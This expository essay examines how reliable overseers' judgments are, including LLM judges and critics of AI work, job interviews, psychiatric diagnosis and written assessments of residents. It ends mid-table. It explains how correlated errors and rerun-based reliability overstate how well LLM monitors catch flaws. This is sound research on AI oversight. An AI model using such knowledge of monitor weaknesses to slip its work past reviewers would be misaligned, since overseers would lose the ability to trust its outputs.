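# Structured and open-ended judgment as sources of reliable oversight

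## What an overseer's judgment is made of and how its reliability is measured

An AI system's overseer is a person or another AI system that examines its work, such as an answer, a program or a plan, and gives a score, a verdict or a comment. Developers use this oversight signal to train the AI, select among its outputs or decide whether to trust it. Many overseers are now large language models (LLMs). An LLM judge returns a score, a ranking or a verdict, while an LLM critic writes a critique, a free-text account of what is wrong with the work, which usually contains several separate claims.

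A judgment is structured to the extent that somebody has fixed the questions, criteria, scale or combining rule in advance, and open-ended to the extent that the overseer decides what to look at, what to say and how to weigh it. Employers and scientific journals faced this choice long before AI developers did, since an interviewer can follow a script or hold a conversation, and a referee can fill in a form or write a letter. People argue for structure mostly because it makes judgments repeatable, and for open-ended judgment because fixed questions can't cover problems nobody foresaw. Both claims need to be tested by measurement, and most of the tools for this come from psychometrics, the theory of mental testing.

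### Four steps in one review

Suppose an AI coding agent has written a function that stores the files users upload to a website, and a grader has to review it. The grader starts with a form of five yes-or-no questions. Does the code pass the supplied tests? Does it reject files above the size limit? Does it handle a failed write to disk? Does the documentation match what the code does? Did the agent add tests of its own? Four answers are yes, which is enough to pass. The grader then writes a free critique and notes that the function builds the storage path from the file name the user supplies, so a user could overwrite somebody else's files by crafting the name. The grader recommends rejection for this reason.

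Each half of this review had four steps. First, the form's author chose the questions in one half, and the grader chose them in the other. Second, the grader noticed some things in the code and missed others. This happens even when the question is fixed, because two people asked about failed writes may read different lines. Third, the grader scored what turned up as a yes, a no or a "serious". Fourth, the results were combined into a verdict. For the form, this meant counting the answers, which is mechanical combination. In the critique, the grader weighed one flaw against everything that worked, which is clinical combination.

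Any of these steps can be structured while the others are left open. A grader can search freely and then rate each flaw on a fixed severity scale, or answer fixed questions and then decide the overall verdict by feel. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman recommended roughly the second arrangement to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. He advised breaking the problem into aspects, judging each one on facts and independently of the rest, and delaying intuition until the end without banning it. A comparison of "structured" with "unstructured" judgment may therefore change four things at once, and a difference in the results need not come from the step people have in mind.

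An overseer can miss many flaws at the asking step, because it is never asked about them. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, built a security scanner that derives rules from flaws that programmers have already repaired elsewhere. Wherever a program matches a rule, an LLM decides whether the flaw is present. They ran the scanner on an old version of Pillow, an image-processing library, that contained 21 vulnerabilities discovered later. Only five of the 21 reached the LLM. Eight of the others belonged to types of weakness for which the scanner had no rule, so a model better at noticing or scoring would still have missed them.

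### Reliability, validity and agreement by chance

Test-retest reliability is how consistently one judge rates the same case on separate occasions. It can be measured by having a person judge the case again after enough time to forget the first judgment, or by running the same prompt through an LLM again. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls this self-reliability and reports that it was low in several LLM judges. Inter-rater reliability is how far different judges agree on the same cases. Validity is how well a judgment tracks what it is supposed to measure, in this example the real defects in the code. High reliability does not ensure validity, since a grader who approves everything has perfect test-retest reliability but gives no information about which code is defective.

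The percentage of cases on which two judges give the same answer is a misleading measure of agreement whenever one answer is common. The table shows two imaginary batches of 100 programs, for which two graders each answer the question about failed writes. Each grader answers yes for half of the programs in one batch and for nine in ten in the other. In both batches the graders differ on ten programs, five in each direction.

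| | Half get a yes | Nine in ten get a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders answer yes | 45 | 85 |
| Both graders answer no | 45 | 5 |
| The graders differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.45 |

If two graders each answered at random but said yes 90% of the time, they would both say yes on 81% of programs and both say no on 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). For graders who agree 90% of the time, that is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In a more extreme example from Haldar and Hockenmaier, one label covers 95% of the items, so chance agreement is 90.5% and two raters who agree 90% of the time are doing slightly worse than chance.

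Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the answers were pooled and paired at random. For two judges giving yes-or-no answers, it nearly equals kappa. Its advantage is that it works with any number of judges, allows for missing answers, and can count a three-point gap on a five-point scale as worse than a one-point gap. Values of 0.8 and above are conventionally considered good.

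The graders in the right-hand column disagreed no more often than those in the left, yet kappa fell by almost half, because reliability coefficients depend on the cases as well as the judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers with usable output, a standard coefficient of internal consistency (how far the ten items rank the answers alike) was 0.522. Computed from the correct verdicts, which contain no judge error, it was 0.523. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at its measured 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

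Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, test whether an LLM judge's scores stay stable when they add typos, line breaks or synonyms to its prompt, and compare it with human raters only if it passes. They seem right to separate stability from validity. But they also read a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that the model lacks the basic ability to judge, and Zhu objects that the same figure could arise because the samples were all of similar quality. The objection looks sound. It is safe enough to compare two judges on the same cases, but a conclusion about a single judge requires either correct labels to check it against or deliberate variation in the judge or its instructions.

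### Noise and bias

Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide error into bias, which is the average error, and noise, which is the unwanted variation around that average. Mean squared error equals bias² + noise². If a program deserves a 6 and four graders give it 7, 8, 9 and 8, their bias is 2, their noise squared is 0.5, and the mean squared error is 4.5. Anyone can measure noise without knowing the right answer, by giving the same case to several judges and looking at the spread. Kahneman calls this a noise audit. At an insurance company he described to Nesterak, executives expected their underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, and the audit found about 55%. Measuring bias requires an outside standard, because repeating the judgment does not reveal it.

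Noise itself has three parts. *Level noise* is a difference in overall severity, as when one grader marks everything a point lower than another. *Pattern noise* is a difference in how judges rank the cases, as when two graders order the same ten programs differently because one minds missing tests and the other minds unclear names. *Occasion noise* is variation in one judge's judgments of the same case from one time to another. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies this scheme to cancer radiotherapy. One oncologist habitually outlines larger target areas than a colleague (level), the two differ over particular types of tumor (pattern), and either may draw differently when tired (occasion).

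Test-retest reliability measures only occasion noise, which makes it misleading for LLM judges. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through an example in which three models rate 120 written requests under four wordings of one rubric, five times each. The scores are simulated, so the figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for any real model. Grouped by kind of noise, the variance divides as follows.

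| Source of variation in the scores | Kind | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between requests that hold across prompts and models | signal | 67.5% |
| Some prompts or models score higher across the board | level noise | 8.6% |
| Prompts and models rank the requests differently | pattern noise | 17.2% |
| Same prompt and model, another run | occasion noise | 6.7% |

Someone who reruns one model with one prompt gets an alpha of about 0.93 and may not test further. But if a different model or an equally good wording would have been just as acceptable, the reliability of a single score is 0.74. Rerunning the same setup five times raises it only to 0.78, because repetition averages out occasion noise but not the larger error from the choice of model and prompt. Four calls spread over two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88.

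Kishore also planted a bias toward longer texts in the simulated models' scores. For every standard deviation of extra length (about ten words), the models add 0.23 points on a six-level scale beyond what the simulated human raters give. All the models share this bias, so it counts as signal in the top row of the table. Scores averaged over prompts and models still correlated at 0.88 with the human ratings. The bias was detectable only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text, which required human scores and a suspicion about length.

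### What unreliability costs, and what averaging buys back

Noise limits validity in a way that one can calculate. Treat each score as true quality plus an error unrelated to it. Reliability, r(xx), is then the share of the variance in the scores that comes from true quality. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904: the correlation between two sets of scores equals the correlation between the underlying true values, multiplied by √(r(xx)·r(yy)). No correlation exceeds 1, so

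r(x,y) ≤ √(r(xx)·r(yy)).

Here x is the overseer's score and y is the criterion, such as the number of defects found once the code is in use. If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.40, their correlation with a perfectly measured criterion cannot exceed √0.40, or about 0.63. If the defect count is also noisy, with a reliability of 0.50, the ceiling drops to about 0.45. The actual correlation, or validity, can be lower than the ceiling. When the criterion is perfectly measured, a perfectly consistent judge has a ceiling of 1, but a validity of zero if the scores are unrelated to the criterion.

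People can easily forget the y in the formula when they test LLM judges against human ratings. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that human ratings averaged by occupation had a reliability of about 0.09, which limits any judge's correlation with them to about 0.30. The paper warns that this figure depends on the assumptions about error and mixes differences between raters with differences between tasks, so it is a rough guide. Still, a correlation of 0.25 with such ratings would not be evidence that a judge is bad.

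Averaging several judges raises the ceiling. When k judges score the same case and their errors are independent, the true part of the average stays as it was and the error variance shrinks to one k-th. The reliability of the average follows from that, in what psychometricians call the Spearman-Brown formula:

r(k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

If one judge has a reliability of 0.40, four judges combined have a reliability of 4 × 0.40 / (1 + 3 × 0.40) = 1.6 / 2.2, or about 0.73.

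| Judges averaged | Reliability | Ceiling on validity (perfect criterion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Human raters are about this reliable. *PainterBench* (2026) uses about 11,000 drawings that people had rated for creativity. A single rating had a reliability of 0.39, and the paper calculates 0.84 for the usual eight ratings combined. More raters do not always make up for less skill, though. In the text ratings that *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyzes, one expert rating a text's consistency had a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.83 for five crowd workers together. For relevance, the crowd workers' combined reliability was 0.82, higher than the 0.71 for three experts together.

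All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. When they are not, the formula makes the judges look more accurate than they are. Suppose true quality still accounts for 40% of the variance in each judge's scores, but the judges' errors correlate at 0.5 because they share a weakness. Their scores then correlate at 0.70, because shared errors also make scores agree. Putting 0.70 into the formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for four judges and a ceiling of 0.95, but their average score correlates with true quality at only about 0.72.

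LLM judges share errors on roughly this scale. A common measure of the loss is the effective number of judges, k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labeled. The errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation would never raise the effective number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. Better models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three frontier models from different companies that were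 each right on 91–93% of comparisons, and found an error correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

### Disagreement as error and as coverage

The discussion so far treats disagreement as a defect, which is fair for verdicts. In Sibony's example in McKinsey Quarterly, a patient gets different diagnoses from two doctors, at least one of whom must be wrong. Free critiques can differ without either being wrong. For example, if a second grader is asked only for a free critique of the upload function, they might not mention the file name and instead write that two users who upload at the same moment can corrupt each other's files. This critique has nothing in common with the first, but both may be correct. Kahneman allowed for this when he told Nesterak that people with different expertise who each make a partial judgment ought to differ.

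Kappa and alpha are hard to apply here because they need both graders to have answered the same question. If the second grader doesn't mention the file name, that grader might have checked it and thought it safe, never looked at it, or considered it too minor to mention. Researchers therefore tend to count the overlap between the graders' lists of claims, but the overlap doesn't show which claims are correct. Suppose each grader lists three problems and one appears on both lists, so the overlap is one in five distinct claims, or 20%. All five problems might be real, in which case keeping only the shared one would discard four real defects. But the four unshared claims might instead be mistakes, and then pooling the lists would pass on four false alarms.

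Wu and colleagues ran their scanner on Pillow ten times without changing anything. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspect locations, but the ten runs together named 243 different locations, and only 56 appeared in every run. Of the five known vulnerabilities that reached the LLM, a typical run reported one and the ten runs together reported four. Some of the variation therefore came from runs finding different real vulnerabilities, but how much is unknown because the researchers did not test the extra findings by running the code. Every run asked the model the same fixed questions, so whenever one run flagged a location and another cleared it, at least one verdict was wrong.

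Consistency is evidence that a judgment is correct, but it is not proof. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude models audit ten small JavaScript projects freely, five times each, and compared the results with those of a scanner that their own company sells. When a model matched one of the scanner's findings, it usually did so in all five runs (134 of 158 findings). Of the 161 findings that the scanner did not have, 80 appeared in only one run. This suggests that recurring claims are more likely to be sound, though the scanner is not a neutral standard. But two claims that the scanner did not have appeared in all 25 runs on their projects. Both were reports that an attacker could insert commands into a database query. In one project, the "database" was a stand-in that printed the query and returned nothing, so there was nothing to attack.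 In the other, the flaw was probably real and the scanner had missed it. Because the models reported both claims equally consistently, the researchers could tell them apart only by reading the code.

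## Structured and unstructured interviews

Hiring is a good place to compare fixed with free questioning, because employers can check an interviewer's judgment against how the person later does the job. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful, follows up at will and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, the employer decides some of this beforehand. For a call-center job, the interviewer might ask every applicant about a time they dealt with an angry customer and rate the answer on an anchored scale, which describes each score in writing. An applicant who blamed the customer might get a 1, while one who found the cause, fixed it and called back might get a 5. The interviewer rates each answer separately, so a charming reply to one question is less likely to raise the scores for the others.

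Interviews that researchers call structured rarely standardize every part of the process. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014), in *The Structured Employment Interview*, checked 104 interviews described in articles from 1997 to 2010 for 15 components of structure and found an average of just under six per interview. The table lists some of these components and the step of the judgment that each mainly affects.

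| Component | Step | Share of interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for every applicant | asking | 74% |
| Limits on prompting and follow-up | asking | 27% |
| Detailed notes | noticing | 19% |
| A rating for each answer, or several scales | scoring | 71% |
| Anchored rating scales | scoring | 66% |
| Statistical combination of the ratings | combining | 11% |

Some articles probably omitted components the interviewers used, so the true shares may be higher. Still, the evidence on structured interviews is mostly about fixing the questions and the scoring. Many of the interviewers could ask follow-up questions freely, and most seem to have combined their ratings by judgment.

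### Agreement between interviewers

Interviewers agree more when interviews are structured. *A Meta-Analysis of Interrater and Internal Consistency Reliability of Selection Interviews* (Conway, Jako and Goodman, 1995) pooled 111 coefficients of inter-rater reliability. *The Employment Interview* (Judge, Higgins and Cable, 2000) reports that, for individual interviews, the meta-analysis found an average of 0.59 for highly structured interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones. Employers use unstructured interviews much more often, so the typical interview is probably close to the lower figure.

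Panels, in which several interviewers question the applicant together, appear far more reliable than separate interviews. *Employment Interview Reliability* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2013) pooled 125 coefficients and found an average of 0.74 for panels and 0.44 for interviewers who met the applicant separately. But the panel figure leaves out much of the error. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) lists three sources of error: an applicant may happen to give a poor answer to a question they could have answered well, they may be ill or distracted that day, and two interviewers may rate the same answer differently. Panel members hear the same answers on the same day, so only the third source makes them disagree. The first two shift all their scores in the same direction and are counted as agreement.

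If the panels and separate interviews behind the two averages were otherwise alike, 44% of the variance in scores would come from differences between applicants that persist across interviews, 30% from whatever was peculiar to one conversation, and 26% from how each interviewer rated it. They probably differed in other ways, so the split is only an illustration. It fits another result from Conway and colleagues, who found that standardizing the questions raised reliability more in separate interviews than in panels, where all the interviewers hear the same questions even if nobody fixed them in advance.

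Much of the variation between interviewers remains even when they follow a fixed script. Huffcutt and colleagues found that when different interviewers held highly structured interviews separately, their ratings agreed less than expected.

### Predicting job performance

Employers care more about validity than about agreement. Validity here means the correlation between interview scores and later job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, using estimates from a reanalysis the same researchers published in 2022. Until then, the standard figures were 0.51 and 0.38, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter.

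The estimates fell partly because of newer data and partly because an earlier statistical correction was too large. A firm that hires on interview scores sees only how the high scorers perform, which makes the correlation between score and performance look weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers correct for this "range restriction" by adjusting the correlation upward. In about 80% of the studies behind such summaries, however, researchers interviewed current employees whom the firm had hired on other grounds, so little of the range was missing. Earlier summaries took the large correction from the minority of studies that needed it and applied it to all of them.

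Validity also varies widely around the average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of structured interviews have validities between 0.18 and 0.66, compared with about zero to 0.40 for unstructured interviews. A badly designed structured interview can therefore predict job performance less accurately than a good unstructured one.

Oh and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion ten years earlier. They reworked a data set that Michael McDaniel and colleagues compiled in 1994, which originally gave validities of 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones. The table shows how their adjustments changed these figures.

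| Estimate of validity for job performance | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations as observed | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Adjusted for missing studies only | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Corrected for range restriction and noisy performance ratings only | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| All of these adjustments | 0.45 | 0.56 |

Unstructured interviews gain more from the range correction because the method first removes noise from the interview scores, and unstructured interviews have noisier scores. But Oh and colleagues applied one correction factor to the whole data set, which Sackett and colleagues later showed to be wrong when most studies test current employees. In a later critique, Oh and two other colleagues argued that range restriction can matter in such studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the firm hired at most one in ten applicants, using a method that correlated above 0.70 with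 the interview under study. They find it implausible that the average study met these conditions, and they seem right.

The adjustment for missing studies is harder to dismiss, because it removes almost the whole difference before any range correction. The method adds the studies that would make the published results symmetrical, in this case 19 on top of the 106 on structured interviews. It assumes that the missing studies are the ones with the lowest validities, which nobody can check. Small studies might also report higher validities for another reason, such as more careful interview design. Structure probably does improve prediction of job performance, and twelve meta-analyses cited by Levashina and colleagues agree that it does, but the size of the advantage is less certain than 0.42 against 0.19 suggests. For performance in training, McDaniel's data showed no advantage, with validities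 of 0.34 for structured interviews and 0.36 for unstructured ones.

### How much of the advantage is reliability

Frank Schmidt and Ryan Zimmerman proposed in 2004 that structured interviews predict better than unstructured ones only because they are more reliable. On this view, both kinds measure the same qualities, but unstructured interviews do so with more noise. Since validity is proportional to the square root of reliability, the hypothesis predicts how far validity should fall when an employer drops the structure. The last row of the table gives the validity each review reported for unstructured interviews, and the rows above it give the predicted validity under three estimates of reliability.

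| Estimates for structured and unstructured interviews | Predicted from McDaniel's 0.44 | Predicted from Sackett's 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilities of 0.84 and 0.71 (Oh and colleagues, for the full range of applicants) | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.37 (Conway and colleagues, averages) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Ceilings on validity of 0.67 and 0.34 (Conway and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.21 |
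| Validity reported for unstructured interviews | 0.33 | 0.19 |

With Conway's average reliabilities, the hypothesis fits McDaniel's data almost exactly. It fits the newer estimates much less well, because reliability would account for a drop only from 0.42 to 0.33, which is less than half the gap. The rest would have to come from what the interviewers asked about. But Conway and colleagues also estimated upper limits on validity that are further apart than their average reliabilities imply, and with those limits reliability could explain nearly all of the newer gap too. Whether the hypothesis holds is still unknown, and depends on how unreliable the unstructured interviews in the validity studies were. A direct test would have several interviewers using each format interview the same applicants separately.

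An employer may be able to get the benefit of structure by averaging unstructured interviews. Schmidt and Zimmerman calculated that three or four together predict as well as one structured interview. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for McDaniel's data, where one interviewer has a validity of 0.33 and a reliability of 0.37. Validity rises to 0.43 with three interviewers and 0.45 with four. If the starting validity is Sackett's 0.19, though, it rises to only 0.26 with four interviewers and cannot exceed 0.31 with any number. In either case the interviewers must meet the applicant separately, because panel members share errors.

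Another remedy would be to identify the good interviewers. Judge and colleagues think interviewers differ vastly, citing a study in which the individual validities of 62 interviewers ranged from −0.10 to 0.65. But each interviewer had completed only about 25 structured interviews. A correlation based on 25 cases has a standard error of about 0.2, so 62 equally skilled interviewers would show roughly the same spread by chance.

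### When an interview makes predictions worse

In 1979 a new law forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season. The school took applicants it had rejected largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. At the end of their training and a year later, these students did not differ meaningfully from the others in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honors. The episode suggests that the interviews added nothing. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes it and reports the paper's own experiments on whether an interview can do harm.

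In the first experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for a particular semester. They knew the student's age, major, year and courses. Before predicting, they also received the student's earlier grade average, which the experimenters told them was the best statistical predictor available. Most of them then used the same kind of background information to make a prediction for another student, whom they had not interviewed.

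The interviews came in three versions. One group of interviewers could ask anything. A second could ask only questions with two possible answers, which the interviewee answered truthfully. A third had the same restriction, but after a break halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random. The interviewee took the first letters of the last two words in each question and said yes if both came from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. "Do you study every day?" would get a yes, because E and D are both in the first half, and "Do you like your major?" would get a no.

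In a second experiment, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of holding one. In half of the recordings the interviewee's answers were truthful, and in the other half they were random throughout. The table shows how well each kind of prediction correlated with the interviewees' later grades.

| Basis of the prediction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone, with no human judgment | 0.65 | 0.37 |
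| Student's prediction without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Student's prediction with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In the first experiment, the interview halved the validity of the predictions, although the interviewers had the earlier grades. Dana and colleagues attribute this to *dilution*, the tendency of irrelevant information to weaken people's use of relevant information. An interviewer who knows that someone's average is 3.2 could predict 3.2. After 20 minutes of conversation about hobbies, sleep and career plans, the interviewer has many more reasons, most of them worthless, to predict a different number.

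Predictions made after random interviews correlated at 0.42 with the real grades, compared with 0.20 after truthful two-option interviews and 0.29 after free ones. With about 25 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Interviewers who received random answers did not rate their interviews as less informative. On a four-point scale of whether the interview had given them valuable information, they averaged 3.31, while the other groups averaged 3.00 and 3.12. The researchers use the term *sensemaking* for people's ability to build a coherent story about someone from almost any set of answers. If an answer doesn't fit, the interviewer revises the story or asks follow-up questions until they get an answer that fits.

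In one real job interview, a candidate who had been told the wrong time arrived 25 minutes late, believing she was five minutes early. One of the interviewers was impressed by how composed she was despite being late, and she got the job. Nobody asked a question that would have tested this impression, and the same behavior could have seemed arrogant. Poor memory probably makes the problem worse. Judge and colleagues cite a study in which managers watched a 20-minute interview and then answered 20 factual questions about it. The average manager got 10 right.

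People who watched recordings of the interviews were only a little more suspicious than those who had asked the questions. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers told the viewers that half of the recordings showed random interviews and asked them to guess which kind they had seen. The viewers recognized 29 of the 32 truthful interviews but also judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be truthful. In a third study, 169 students read a description of the experiment and ranked the interview formats by how much each would help them predict. Of these students, 56% ranked having no interview last, and 57% preferred a random interview to none.

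The evidence for sensemaking is stronger than the evidence for dilution. The second experiment found no harm from interviews. The combined data still show a significant loss of accuracy, but they cover only seven semester averages in one experiment and eight in the other, so a few unusual students could have changed the correlations considerably. Dilution also requires a good predictor, and earlier grades were a strong predictor in the first experiment but a weak one in the second, which may be why the harm appeared only in the first. William Grove and colleagues reported a related pattern among clinicians, whose predictions did worse relative to a formula's when they had interview data. None of the student interviewers in the two experiments conducted a structured interview, though, because even those limited to two-option questions chose the questions themselves.

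Dana and colleagues advise against using unstructured interviews for screening decisions. They concede that an interviewer might discover a rare fact that ought to settle the matter, and that a correlation could miss the value of this discovery because it counts every error alike. They reply that people who can make sense of random answers will probably also see many decisive facts that aren't there. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it, since a semester's grades seldom depend on a single fact.

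They argue more broadly that an interview's validity is hard to interpret without knowing how well the same judge would do without the interview. A correlation of 0.31 would look respectable in a hiring study, but here it was lower than the judges achieved without interviews. The same comparison matters for structured interviews. Judge and colleagues calculated in 2000 that a firm already using a cognitive ability test would raise the validity of its selection process only from 0.53 to 0.54 by adding a structured interview, if the interview's validity is not corrected for range restriction. The case for structured interviews has improved since then, because validity estimates for cognitive tests have fallen further than those for structured interviews. When Sackett and colleagues combined six common selection methods using the new estimates, the structured interview had the largest weight,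 0.39, compared with 0.23 for cognitive ability.

### Psychiatric diagnosis from a recording or a fresh interview

Psychiatrists also make diagnoses by interviewing people, and they have measured how much of their agreement comes from hearing the same interview. Their main structured tool is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which follows the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. The interviewer reads out set questions about each symptom, asks follow-up questions when an answer is unclear, and records whether the symptom is present. A rule then turns the symptoms into a diagnosis. For major depression, the patient must have had at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest.

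When the association tested the fifth edition of the manual, DSM-5, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. They questioned patients in their usual way, with the new criteria at hand. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reported a kappa of 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depressive disorder. Kappas for earlier editions had usually been higher, and critics blamed the new criteria.

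Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues (2015), in *Method Matters*, showed that the drop could be explained by how agreement was measured. They gave the SCID to 339 psychiatric patients, using the older DSM-IV criteria. For 49 of them, a second clinician made a diagnosis from a recording of the interview. For 218, a second clinician held a new interview. The average kappa was 0.80 with the recordings and 0.47 with the new interviews, although the criteria and the interview script were the same. The patients' own reports of their symptoms were very stable between the two interviews, and changes in those reports were not associated with changes in diagnosis, so the disagreement mostly did not come from patients getting better or worse.

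A recording preserves many of the first interviewer's choices. If a patient says no to both low mood and loss of interest, the interviewer skips the other questions about current depression. A second clinician who listens to the recording never hears answers that might have led to another diagnosis, and can tell from the skipped questions what the first one concluded. In a new interview, the patient may describe the same month a little differently and answer yes, and the interviewer then asks the remaining questions. A fixed script can therefore still produce different evidence, because later questions depend on earlier answers.

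One can measure the reliability of an LLM critic in the same two ways. A developer could give several LLM judges the critique of the file-upload function and ask each how serious the file-name flaw is. This is like rescoring a recording, because the judges might agree closely, but only about how to score a flaw that somebody else had already found. The developer could instead delete the critique and have the critic review the program again, which also tests whether it would look at the file name a second time. A developer who plans to use one fresh critique per program needs the second figure, and the first will usually overstate the critic's reliability.

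However, the size of the gap in psychiatry doesn't carry over to AI oversight. Interviewers in psychiatry disagree partly because a patient gives new answers in each interview. Overseers who review finished work, such as a program, don't have this source of disagreement because the text is the same each time they read it. It returns if they question the AI about what it did, because the AI may answer differently each time.

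### Job interviews by an AI voice agent

The studies so far compare scripts with conversations, but interviewers do not always follow their script. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that shows what can happen when an interviewer follows it more closely. Between March and June 2025, PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines, randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The human recruiters and the AI used the same guide of up to 14 topics, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardized test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter made every hiring decision.

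The table compares applications assigned directly to a human with those assigned directly to the AI. The last two rows come from the interviews for which the researchers had transcripts.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 13,557 | 40,103 |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Started and stayed at least a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |
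| Average number of topics covered | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Interviewer ended the interview because the applicant failed a requirement | 25% | 7% |

Offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and one-month retention by 17%, all measured per application. Of the firm's recruiters who were surveyed, 61% had predicted that the AI's interviews would be of lower quality. These gains occurred even though 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons.

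There is little sign that the extra hires were weaker. They should have been if recruiters had simply been more lenient toward interviews they had not conducted themselves. About 68% of the offers after AI interviews led to a job start, compared with 65% after human ones, and 82% of those who started in each group stayed for a month. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports a 6% retention advantage for the AI group among people who had started work, but the figure in the paper is for people who had accepted an offer, some of whom never started. In the abstract of a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

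Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected better information because its interviews were more consistent while still responding to the individual applicant. The transcripts fit this explanation. Half of the AI's interviews covered ten or more topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones, and among human-led interviews, those that covered more topics led to more offers. But some of the difference in coverage must come from the recruiters' habit of ending interviews early, which may have been sensible when an applicant lived too far away. The AI also interviewed people sooner after they applied. Applicants in this market often apply to several firms at once, so speed alone could have raised the number who took the job. The experiment changed the interviewer, the consistency and the speed together, so it cannot separate their effects. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026)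 adds that one provider, one labor market and one type of job are a narrow basis for predictions about hiring elsewhere. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm.

The AI standardized only the questioning, and recruiters still differed in how readily they made offers. Recruiters who made more offers after human interviews also made more after AI interviews, with a correlation of 0.87 across recruiters. Local differences in applicants and jobs may explain part of this correlation. After AI interviews, recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test than they did after human interviews.

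## Written comments by human assessors

Interviewers usually reduce their observations to a score. Doctors who supervise trainees often write comments as well, and researchers have tested how much other people can learn from the comments alone. The results are among the best evidence that open-ended judgment can be reliable, though the studies measured a narrower kind of reliability than it first appears.

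### Ranking residents from comments alone

Residents are qualified doctors training in a specialty. Internal medicine residents at the University of Toronto start a new rotation every month, and a supervising physician completes a report on them at the end of each one. The report has 18 items rated from 1 to 5, an overall rating and a free-text box for a general impression, including strengths and areas for improvement.

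In *The Hidden Value of Narrative Comments for Assessment*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and Eva (2017) gave 24 internists from outside the program only the written comments on first-year residents. Each internist read a full year of comments on 15 or 16 residents, sorted the residents into four groups from outstanding to unsafe, and ranked them within each group, which took about 45 minutes. The internists then did the same for 15 or 16 other residents, using only the first three comments of the year on each, which took 15 to 20 minutes. About four internists ranked each resident. The internists had at least two years' experience with such reports but no training in interpreting the comments.

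The table shows the reliability of the rankings in the two cohorts of residents. The figures for two readers of a full year of comments and for four readers of three comments were calculated from the others with the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Comments read | One reader | Two readers | Four readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year (at least eight) | 0.60 and 0.73 | 0.75 and 0.84 | 0.85 and 0.91 |
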